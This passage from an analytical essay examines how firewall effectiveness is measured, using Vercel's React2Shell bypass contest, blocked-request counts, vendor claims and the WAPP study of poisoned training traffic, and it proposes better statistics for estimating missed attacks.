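Nothing in Vercel's account suggests that a trained model decided which requests to block. The company describes detection as pattern matching and parsing, and mentions AI only as a surprisingly good tool for reproducing researchers' reports. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* also describes rules set to block by default, including an additional one aimed at bypasses. The contest shows how well a team of people repaired a firewall under pressure, but it is not evidence for or against learned WAFs.

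In the English edition of its June post, Cloudflare argues that detection has to be in place before anyone discovers a vulnerability, and says that its model catches new variants before they become public. Cloudflare also cites React2Shell in the post, but the protection in that case was a managed rule deployed before the official advisory. Cloudflare could test its claim about the model by replaying the first React2Shell attacks through the version it was running in November 2025, with the new rules switched off. If that version gave the attacks low scores, it would have detected an attack that its developers had not yet heard of.

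The contest was also narrow, because every technique had to exploit the same known flaw. This made the defenders' job easier in one respect, since they knew what the attack had to achieve and could write rules for that flaw instead of for SQL injection in general. Researchers still found at least 20 bypasses, most of them reported within a day. A WAF that has to detect whole classes of attack, on applications its makers have never seen, presumably has more gaps.

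A firewall's success against React2Shell is also weak evidence that it will stop attacks on the next flaw. Within days of the disclosure, researchers found two more vulnerabilities in the same part of React, and Vercel had to update its WAF again. More followed in May 2026, ranging from denial of service to cross-site scripting. According to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026), rules it had written for two earlier React flaws already covered at least some of the new ones. Rules can therefore block attacks on related flaws, but a vendor has to check this each time.

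### Six million blocked attempts

Vercel reports that its WAF blocked more than 6 million attempts to exploit React2Shell, 2.3 million of them in one 24-hour period. This count shows heavy demand for protection, but not how many other attempts got through. Repetition can also inflate it, since a program that sends the same request a million times adds a million to the total, even though the last copy is no harder to block than the first.

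According to CyberScoop, the security company GreyNoise recorded more than 8.1 million attempted attacks on its sensors, and another company, VulnCheck, counted nearly 200 valid public exploits. The attempts outnumber the exploits by about 40,000 to one, so most attempts were probably copies or slight variations.

A count of blocked requests is a poor measure of how many criminals a WAF has stopped, because some of the requests aren't attacks. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* examines traffic after the October 2026 disclosure of a different pair of flaws. The company stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and about a third of them carried a label describing them as defensive, for example as an authorized check for exposed servers. An attacker can use the same label, and the share for React2Shell may have been different.

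Vercel does have a way to count what the WAF missed. It added a second defence inside the application software, which refuses to run code in the way that React2Shell requires. This layer doesn't judge the text of a request. If an attack passes the WAF and reaches the vulnerable step, the second layer stops it, records it and alerts the security team. Let $K$ be the number of attacks that the WAF blocks and $B$ the number that the second layer catches afterwards. Over the same period and the same sites, the WAF's detection rate against this flaw is then approximately

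$$\frac{K}{K+B}.$$

Vercel's account doesn't include $B$. With $K$ at 6 million, the rate would be 99.99% if $B$ were 600 and 99.0% if $B$ were 60,000. Vercel cites these logs in calling the WAF "highly effective", which could describe either rate. The second layer covers 96% of Vercel's traffic, and it would not record an attack that reached its goal by a different route, although Vercel says that nobody has found such a route.

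This is still one of the best designs for measuring a production WAF, because the evidence of a miss comes from the application rather than from another filter that inspects the same text. But even a published $B$ would mostly describe attackers who copied a public exploit, and the contest is better evidence about attackers who write their own.

### Standing bounties

Many vendors also pay for reports all year round, and these can uncover failures unrelated to detection. Deshpande, Mitchell and Garofalo, in *How we mitigated a vulnerability in Cloudflare’s ACME validation logic*, describe one that the security company FearsOff reported through Cloudflare's bounty programme in October 2025. Websites prove that they own their address by answering an automatic check at a particular location, and Cloudflare switched off some WAF features there so that they would not interfere. Because of a logic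 error, the features also stayed off for requests unrelated to a valid check.

Techzine's *Cloudflare vulnerability made every host accessible* dates the report to 9 October and the permanent fix to 27 October. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone exploited the error. Even a perfect model would not have helped on this route, as with a parsing discrepancy. Testing only the model would not have revealed the problem, nor would sending thousands of attacks to an ordinary page.

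Cloudflare (2026) announced its own contest on 27 October 2026, as part of the same bounty programme. It invited researchers to get past the WAF's protections for PHP, the programming language behind many websites, and "capture the flag". In such contests the flag is usually a hidden piece of data that a participant can obtain only if the attack works. A captured flag would therefore rule out a problem with many academic bypass rates, which may count attacks that passed only because the changes made to them had left them harmless.

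The contest came six days after the disclosure of two critical PHP flaws, nicknamed php2shell. Cloudflare (2026) had deployed default rules against them before the disclosure. These rules use signals from both the request and the application's response to try to stop the attack and keep exposed data from reaching the attacker. Fastly notes that php2shell has no telltale text to match, because the exploit depends on making a request fail at a particular moment. A classifier that reads only the text of a request, like most of those in the research literature, would therefore have little evidence of the attack. If the contest centres on these flaws, its results will measure Cloudflare's rules more than its attack score.

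### What a count of bypasses can show

A detection rate counts missed attacks the same way whether they exploit one gap or twenty. The hundreds of attacks that GenSQLi got past ModSecurity, for example, probably exploited only a few gaps. A count of unique bypass techniques comes closer to the number of gaps in a WAF, and so to the work needed to repair it. It also better reflects the attacker's position, because someone who knows one unrepaired bypass can use it every time, even if the WAF stops 99.99% of everyone else's attempts.

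The number of unique bypasses depends on who decides which ones are unique. Vercel both judged its contest and paid the rewards, so it saved 50,000 dollars each time it counted two similar bypasses as one. Researchers had an incentive to argue that similar bypasses were separate. There is no evidence that Vercel judged unfairly, but such disagreements could produce a difference about as large as that between 20 and 23.

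A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how many attempts the researchers made. Twenty successes would be 1.7% of all requests if each of the 116 researchers tried ten, but 0.0017% if each tried 10,000. For the same reason, bypass counts can't be used to rank vendors. A company that offers a small prize and receives three bypasses may have a worse WAF than one that offers 50,000 dollars and receives 20.

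The count is also not a measure of how many bypasses remain. Vercel received most of its reports in the first 24 hours, fewer in the next 24, and then occasional, increasingly sophisticated ones. The slowdown could mean that the WAF was running out of gaps, but researchers also lose interest when the easy prizes are gone, and the contest eventually closed. A criminal who had found a bypass worth more than 50,000 dollars had no reason to report it.

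Duplicate reports could help here. By a standard estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, the chance that the next valid report describes a new technique is about

$$\frac{n_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of valid reports so far and $n_1$ is the number of techniques that appeared in only one of them. If Vercel's 38 valid reports all concerned the 20 techniques it paid for, $n_1$ could be anything from 2 to 19, which puts the chance between 5% and 50%. Vercel must know the real number. The estimate would be rough, because it assumes a firewall that stays the same while Vercel was repairing its own, but it would say more about the remaining gaps than the count of 20 does. Publishing $n_1$ would also give nothing useful to attackers.

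The prize gives an idea of what a bypass costs, which a percentage or a count of bypasses does not. In December 2025, Vercel's offer of 50,000 dollars per bypass drew about 20 bypasses of its freshly updated production WAF, most of them within two days. If Vercel repeated the offer for the same flaw today and nobody claimed it for a month, that would be good evidence that the repairs had made bypasses harder to find, provided as many skilled people had tried.

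Vendors decide which of these results the public sees. Vercel and Cloudflare both reported gaps found by outsiders or their own tools, and both presented their repairs as successful. A vendor whose contest produced bypasses it couldn't fix would have good reasons to keep quiet, including its customers' safety. Published contests are therefore likely to make repair look easier than it usually is. Reports of the bypasses are more trustworthy, since a vendor has little to gain from inventing flaws in its own product, and Vercel paid 50,000 dollars for each bypass.

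## Evidence from firewalls in live use

Calculating a WAF's detection rate requires knowing how many attacks it flagged and how many it missed. Researchers in a laboratory know both because they sent the attacks themselves. On a live site, nobody labels all the traffic, and the list of blocked requests doesn't include the attacks that got through, so it can't show how many the WAF missed.

Staff could label a random sample of the requests that the WAF let through, but this would take an impractical amount of work. The site imagined earlier receives 10 million requests a day, 10,000 of them attacks, and its WAF has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. The WAF lets through about 9.9 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Staff would have to examine nearly 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those attacks, and far more to tell a detection rate of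 99% from one of 98%.

### What operators can count

Counts of blocked requests are hard to interpret. Vercara, a security company owned by DigiCert, classed 62.23% of the traffic through its WAF as malicious in August 2025, 14.86% in December and 22.48% in February 2026. Changes in the mix of customers may explain much of this variation, since the number of requests nearly doubled between September and November.

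The label "malicious" is also broad. The December figures match November's count of rule violations, so Vercara apparently calls any request that violates a rule malicious. In September, requests that break internet standards were the largest category in its report, at 56.29%. Faulty software sends such requests too, and Vercara says that some malformed traffic is unintentional.

Complaints reveal some false alarms, but a visitor who gets an error page may leave without complaining. A WAF that only logs requests causes no such complaints, whatever its false alarm rate, because it doesn't block anyone.

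Operators can also replay past traffic. Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026) recommends checking a rule against a site's earlier requests before using it to block traffic. Rules with very few matches are safer to switch on, and a sudden rise in matches may mean false alarms, for instance on a site where customers submit formatted text. Replay shows how much traffic a rule would have blocked, but a person still has to decide which of those requests were attacks. It also can't show how attackers would react to the new rule.

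Ordinary logs also don't show whether other rules would have caught a blocked request, because a traditional WAF stops inspecting a request once one rule blocks it. Cloudflare's attack score already runs on every request before the firewall takes any action, and in March 2026 the company offered selected customers a system that does the same with every signature. An operator with this system could count the live requests that only the model flagged and check a sample by hand.

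Running two detectors side by side even allows an estimate of what both missed. If the rules catch $n_1$ confirmed attacks, the model catches $n_2$, and $n_{12}$ of these are the same attacks, the total number of attacks is roughly

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}},$$

provided the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Cloudflare's probably don't, because the attack score learned largely from requests that the rules had caught. If both tend to miss the same attacks, the estimate is too low and both look better than they are.

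Companies find some misses later, when they discover a break-in or search old logs for a newly published exploit. A count of these misses leaves out undiscovered attacks. Cloudflare is developing a system that also inspects the application's response, so a normal-looking export request would raise an alarm if it returned 5,000 credit card numbers.

"False positive" can mean something different outside the laboratory. In its explanation of that system, Cloudflare says that blocking a SQL injection might be a false positive if the application isn't vulnerable to it. Most laboratory tests would count the same block as a correct detection.

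### WAPP: learning from traffic that may contain attacks

The missing labels are also a problem for a WAF that learns on the site it protects, because attacks that get past the existing filter enter its training data. *WAPP*, published by Cyshield's researchers in September 2026, measures the damage this does and tests ways to prevent it. The experiments sent generated traffic to three test applications behind Coraza and the CRS, so they test live learning under controlled conditions and don't provide evidence from a production site.

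The program works out which type, range and characters each field should accept. It tries each new rule without blocking anything and replays legitimate values and known attacks through it. An operator then decides whether to enforce the rule.

Without safeguards, a small number of attack requests in the training data was enough to ruin a rule. After training on 990 clean requests, the rule for a username field blocked all ten test attacks. With about two attack requests added, it let through 17% of the test attacks on average. With five it let through half, and with ten it let through all of them. The rule raised no false alarms at any contamination level the researchers checked, so an operator would have had no warning.

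WAPP's safeguards discard requests that the CRS has flagged and ban a source after three such requests. The program learns only from requests that the application answered successfully. It also writes no rule until it has 50 observations from 50 internet addresses, and it requires the traffic to span at least 12 hours. The safeguard that helped most concerns punctuation: a rule allows a special character only if the character appears in at least 90% of the observed values. (An optional limit on requests from one address contributed nothing.)

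The researchers tested the safeguards on a data set of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests. They compared the safeguards with no filtering and with a 2003 method by Kruegel and Vigna, which learns the usual length, characters and structure of each parameter.

| Training method | Rules that admit at least one attack | Attacks admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 72.7% | 34.9% |
| Kruegel and Vigna | 54.5% | 28.8% |
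| All seven safeguards | 11.1% | 9.1% |

The abstract presents this as an increase in "poisoning resilience" from 53% to 90%, and gives 62% for the older method. This measure combines the table's two columns, so the 90% is not a detection rate.

False alarms were the main problem. With the default safeguards, no test attack got past the rules for the username field or a comment field, even when 10% of the training traffic was poisoned. But the rules also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment. In a related test, the WAF rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few other comments contained a comma or an exclamation mark. Across two of the applications, fields with a narrow format, such as numbers, raised no false alarms, while text fields had false-alarm rates between 33% and 47%.

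Lowering the 90% requirement to 10% cut false alarms on usernames from 28 of 43 to none, and the rule still blocked all 13 genuine attacks in that test. However, the lower setting may let poisoning work again. The researchers had tested the requirement against poisoning only at values between 70% and 95%. In another experiment, an attacker with 60 addresses got a chosen character into as many as 50% of the observed values, which was too few to meet the 90% requirement but would easily meet one of 10%.

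Rules that a language model wrote from the same filtered traffic blocked none of 50 legitimate usernames, whereas those from WAPP's statistical procedure blocked 38. On the comment field, the language model's rule had a false alarm rate of 26%, compared with 78% for the statistical rule, but it let through two of ten attacks that the statistical rule blocked. The researchers preferred the statistical procedure, partly because it costs nothing to run. The language model cost about two cents per run, which most shops would pay to avoid turning away three-quarters of their users.

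To see what learned rules add to the CRS, the researchers tried 11 disguised attacks against it at level 1 with the recommended threshold of 5. Five got through: three cross-site scripting attacks and two path traversal attacks, which try to reach files the site isn't meant to serve. None of the five SQL injections did. The researchers then sent each of the five successful attacks to two narrow fields, a search term and a page number. The learned rules blocked all ten requests and accepted two harmless ones.

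The ten-out-of-ten result is less impressive than it sounds, because a field that accepts only numbers rejects every attack that contains anything else. The financial institution's WAF described earlier achieved much the same by checking types and lengths. The researchers also counted a bypass as confirmed when the CRS let it through, without showing that it harmed the application. In a separate test, the rule for the same application's search field blocked 7 of 50 legitimate searches.

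### What operators' settings do to protection

A WAF in log-only mode stops no attacks, however many it detects. Operators usually start in this mode and plan to switch to blocking after tuning. The switch often stalls, according to the security company IONIX, and an outside scan still detects a WAF. F5 (2026) says false positives keep "most WAFs" in passive monitoring, but it gives no figure and sells a product meant to solve the problem.

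DEVOPSdigest's *Most Organizations Are Dissatisfied with Their Web Application Firewalls (WAFs)* reports an older, vendor-linked survey in which 43% of organisations used their WAF only for alerts. If that were still true and attackers spread their attempts evenly across organisations, WAFs that detect 99% of attacks would stop only 56%. In the same survey, 86% of organisations reported attacks that had got past their WAF within a year. That figure doesn't measure detection, because a WAF that only raises alerts lets through even the attacks it detects.

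A high blocking threshold can have the same effect as log-only mode. In the WAPP experiments, the CRS blocked all five standard attacks at its recommended threshold of 5 and none at a threshold of 100, although the WAF would still officially be in blocking mode.

Exclusions are harder to assess. Obba, in *Get better visibility for the WAF with payload logging*, calls false alarms inevitable at Cloudflare's scale and says that customers have to tune the default settings. Excluding one rule on one page may barely reduce protection, but switching the rule off for the whole site removes its protection from every page. Vendors and researchers don't seem to have published how many attacks pass through typical exclusions. Operators could measure this by replaying a set of known attacks before and after each change.

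Firewalls that limit the size of the requests they inspect leave a gap that any attacker can look for, and five of the ten products open-appsec lists let padded attacks through. Inspecting everything takes more computing time, and rejecting oversized requests can break file uploads. To choose between these options, an operator needs to know how many legitimate requests exceed the limit, which the logs should show.

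Attackers can also bypass the WAF. Cloud WAFs usually run on a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers that receives a site's traffic and forwards it to the application server. If the application server also accepts requests directly from the internet, anyone who finds its address can send it requests that don't pass through the WAF.

Zafran, another security company, examined more than 140,000 domains with such protection and traced 8,000 of them to 36,000 servers that it could reach directly. Only about 6% of the domains were exposed, but nearly 40% of Fortune 100 companies had at least one of them. JPMorganChase's main website was exposed until the bank and Zafran fixed it. Akamai (2024) replied that this was a mistake in customers' configuration and not a vulnerability in the WAF. That distinction is fair, but a customer with an exposed server is unprotected in either case.

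*Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) reports a higher share, 727 of 4,766 domains (15.25%), at three CDN providers that revealed the application server's address when a customer shut down the CDN service. The 15% therefore doesn't apply to sites with active protection, but an attacker who noted the address could use it after the customer moved to another provider.

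CyCognito, which sells tools for finding systems without a WAF, reports that more than half of the cloud-hosted systems at the enterprises it examined had no WAF, and that nearly 40% of the cloud-hosted systems that collect personal data had none. The enterprises used 12 different WAF products on average, so a company with one well-tested WAF may also rely on eleven others.

### What vendors claim about production

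Akamai introduced AI-based detections in March 2026. *Build Transformative Security with AI-Powered WAF Detections* (Walter, 2026) describes models that search Akamai's traffic for new attacks and propose protections. The system checks the proposed protections against real traffic, and human experts review them before release. Customers can choose whether a detection raises an alert or blocks the request. According to Akamai's documentation, *Responsible use of AI in App & API Protector and related solutions*, the detections are optional, so a customer may not be using them.

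Walter says that testing showed "a zero false-positive impact", but she doesn't say what kinds of site were tested, how, or with how many requests. Without those details, readers can't work out an upper limit on the false alarm rate. The phrase might also mean that the new detections added no false alarms to those Akamai's WAF already produced.

The evidence shown is two screenshots. One shows a disguised SQL injection from an AI-driven tool, but Walter notes that the disguise would have kept it from running in a database. The other shows an attack that the new models identified, but other security controls had already flagged the request as suspicious. Neither shows the new models stopping a working attack that Akamai would otherwise have missed.

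Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026), the June post discussed in the previous section, says that the company runs its learned model on every request, though Cloudflare's product documentation lists exceptions. The post also claims that a new rule reaches the whole network in under 30 seconds. The post gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or count of new attacks that the model caught before the rules did.

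The same post recommends defining what valid requests to an API look like and rejecting everything else. Cloudflare says this defeats an attacker who generates thousands of variants of an attack. WAPP's results suggest that it works well for numbers and other narrow fields. For free text, a definition loose enough to accept what customers normally type can also let attacks through.

F5 reports 98% "efficacy" and 1% false positives for its AI-powered WAF, both from internal tests. Another F5 page, *Frontline defense for frontier AI threats*, calls the same 98% "accuracy", which is a different measure unless F5 defines it otherwise. The 1% could be the share of flags that are wrong, which would be an excellent result, or the share of legitimate requests that the WAF flags, which would give a busy site far too many false alarms to fit F5's claim that customers can block without affecting their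 applications. F5 doesn't describe the traffic or the attacks used in the tests.

### Change over time

A laboratory score goes out of date as the site, the attacks and the firewall change. Cloudflare, for example, has more than 700 active managed rules, and its *Changelog* (2026) lists emergency releases on 7 and 15 May 2026 as well as regular ones on 11 and 20 May.

Retraining helps a model keep up with changes in traffic, but it also gives attackers more opportunities to poison the training data. WAPP leaves those changes to future work. A vendor could measure them by running a frozen copy of its model in log-only mode beside the updated one. If people then labelled a sample of the requests on which the two models disagree, the vendor would learn whether retraining had improved detection or mostly changed which customers get blocked.

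### Speed of repair

Suppose that attackers begin to use a new exploit and send $A_1$ attacks before the vendor repairs its WAF and $A_2$ afterwards. If the detection rate is $d_1$ before the repair and $d_2$ after it, the number of attacks that get through is

$$(1-d_1)A_1 + (1-d_2)A_2.$$

A hypothetical WAF detects 95% of attacks at first and all of them after a repair at 12 hours. A second WAF detects 99% from the start, but its vendor doesn't repair it during the first week. At a steady 100 attacks an hour, the first lets through 60 attacks that week and the second 168. But if 10,000 attacks arrive in the first 12 hours, the first lets through 500 of them and the second 100. For a site where a single successful attack is a disaster, the early hours may matter more than the weekly total.

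The published repair times are hard to use in this formula. Cloudflare gives 12 hours as its traditional target for getting from a fresh proof of concept to a working rule, and says this is no longer fast enough. The 30 seconds cover only the last step, sending out a finished rule. Akamai's *Rethinking F5?*, a marketing page, promises global protection "in hours". Both vendors give typical or target times, and neither gives a distribution of actual times. They may also start counting late, because attackers can use a flaw before a vendor hears of it.

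Advance notice makes a large difference. Cloudflare could protect customers against React2Shell before the advisory, but it says it received minimal notice of a dozen React and Next.js flaws in May 2026. When Cloudflare listed them, existing rules covered one and the company was still investigating two others. For five, individual customers could write their own rule, but a general rule might break applications. Cloudflare considered the remaining four impossible to block safely with a managed rule, so it could only tell customers to update their software.

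A vendor that releases rules quickly may also appear to protect its customers better than it does. A rule written within an hour may stop the published exploit but miss the first variation on it, or it may block legitimate requests and lead operators to switch it off. The rule also doesn't protect customers who run the firewall in log-only mode.

To settle the question for a particular flaw, a vendor would have to publish when the first attack appeared in its stored traffic, when the rule began to block, and how many attacks reached applications in the meantime. Outsiders would also need to know how many false alarms the rule caused in the following weeks and how the repaired version did in a new adaptive test. The replay suggested earlier for React2Shell would show whether the learned component had made the repair less urgent.

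Comparing two vendors is harder because their customers differ. A large hosting company could randomly assign similar sites to one WAF or the other for several months, with both in blocking mode. It could then count the attacks that reach the applications, using a sensor inside the software, as Vercel's second layer does. Sending a copy of the same traffic to both products would be easier, but attackers would adapt only to the one that blocks them, giving the other an unfair advantage.
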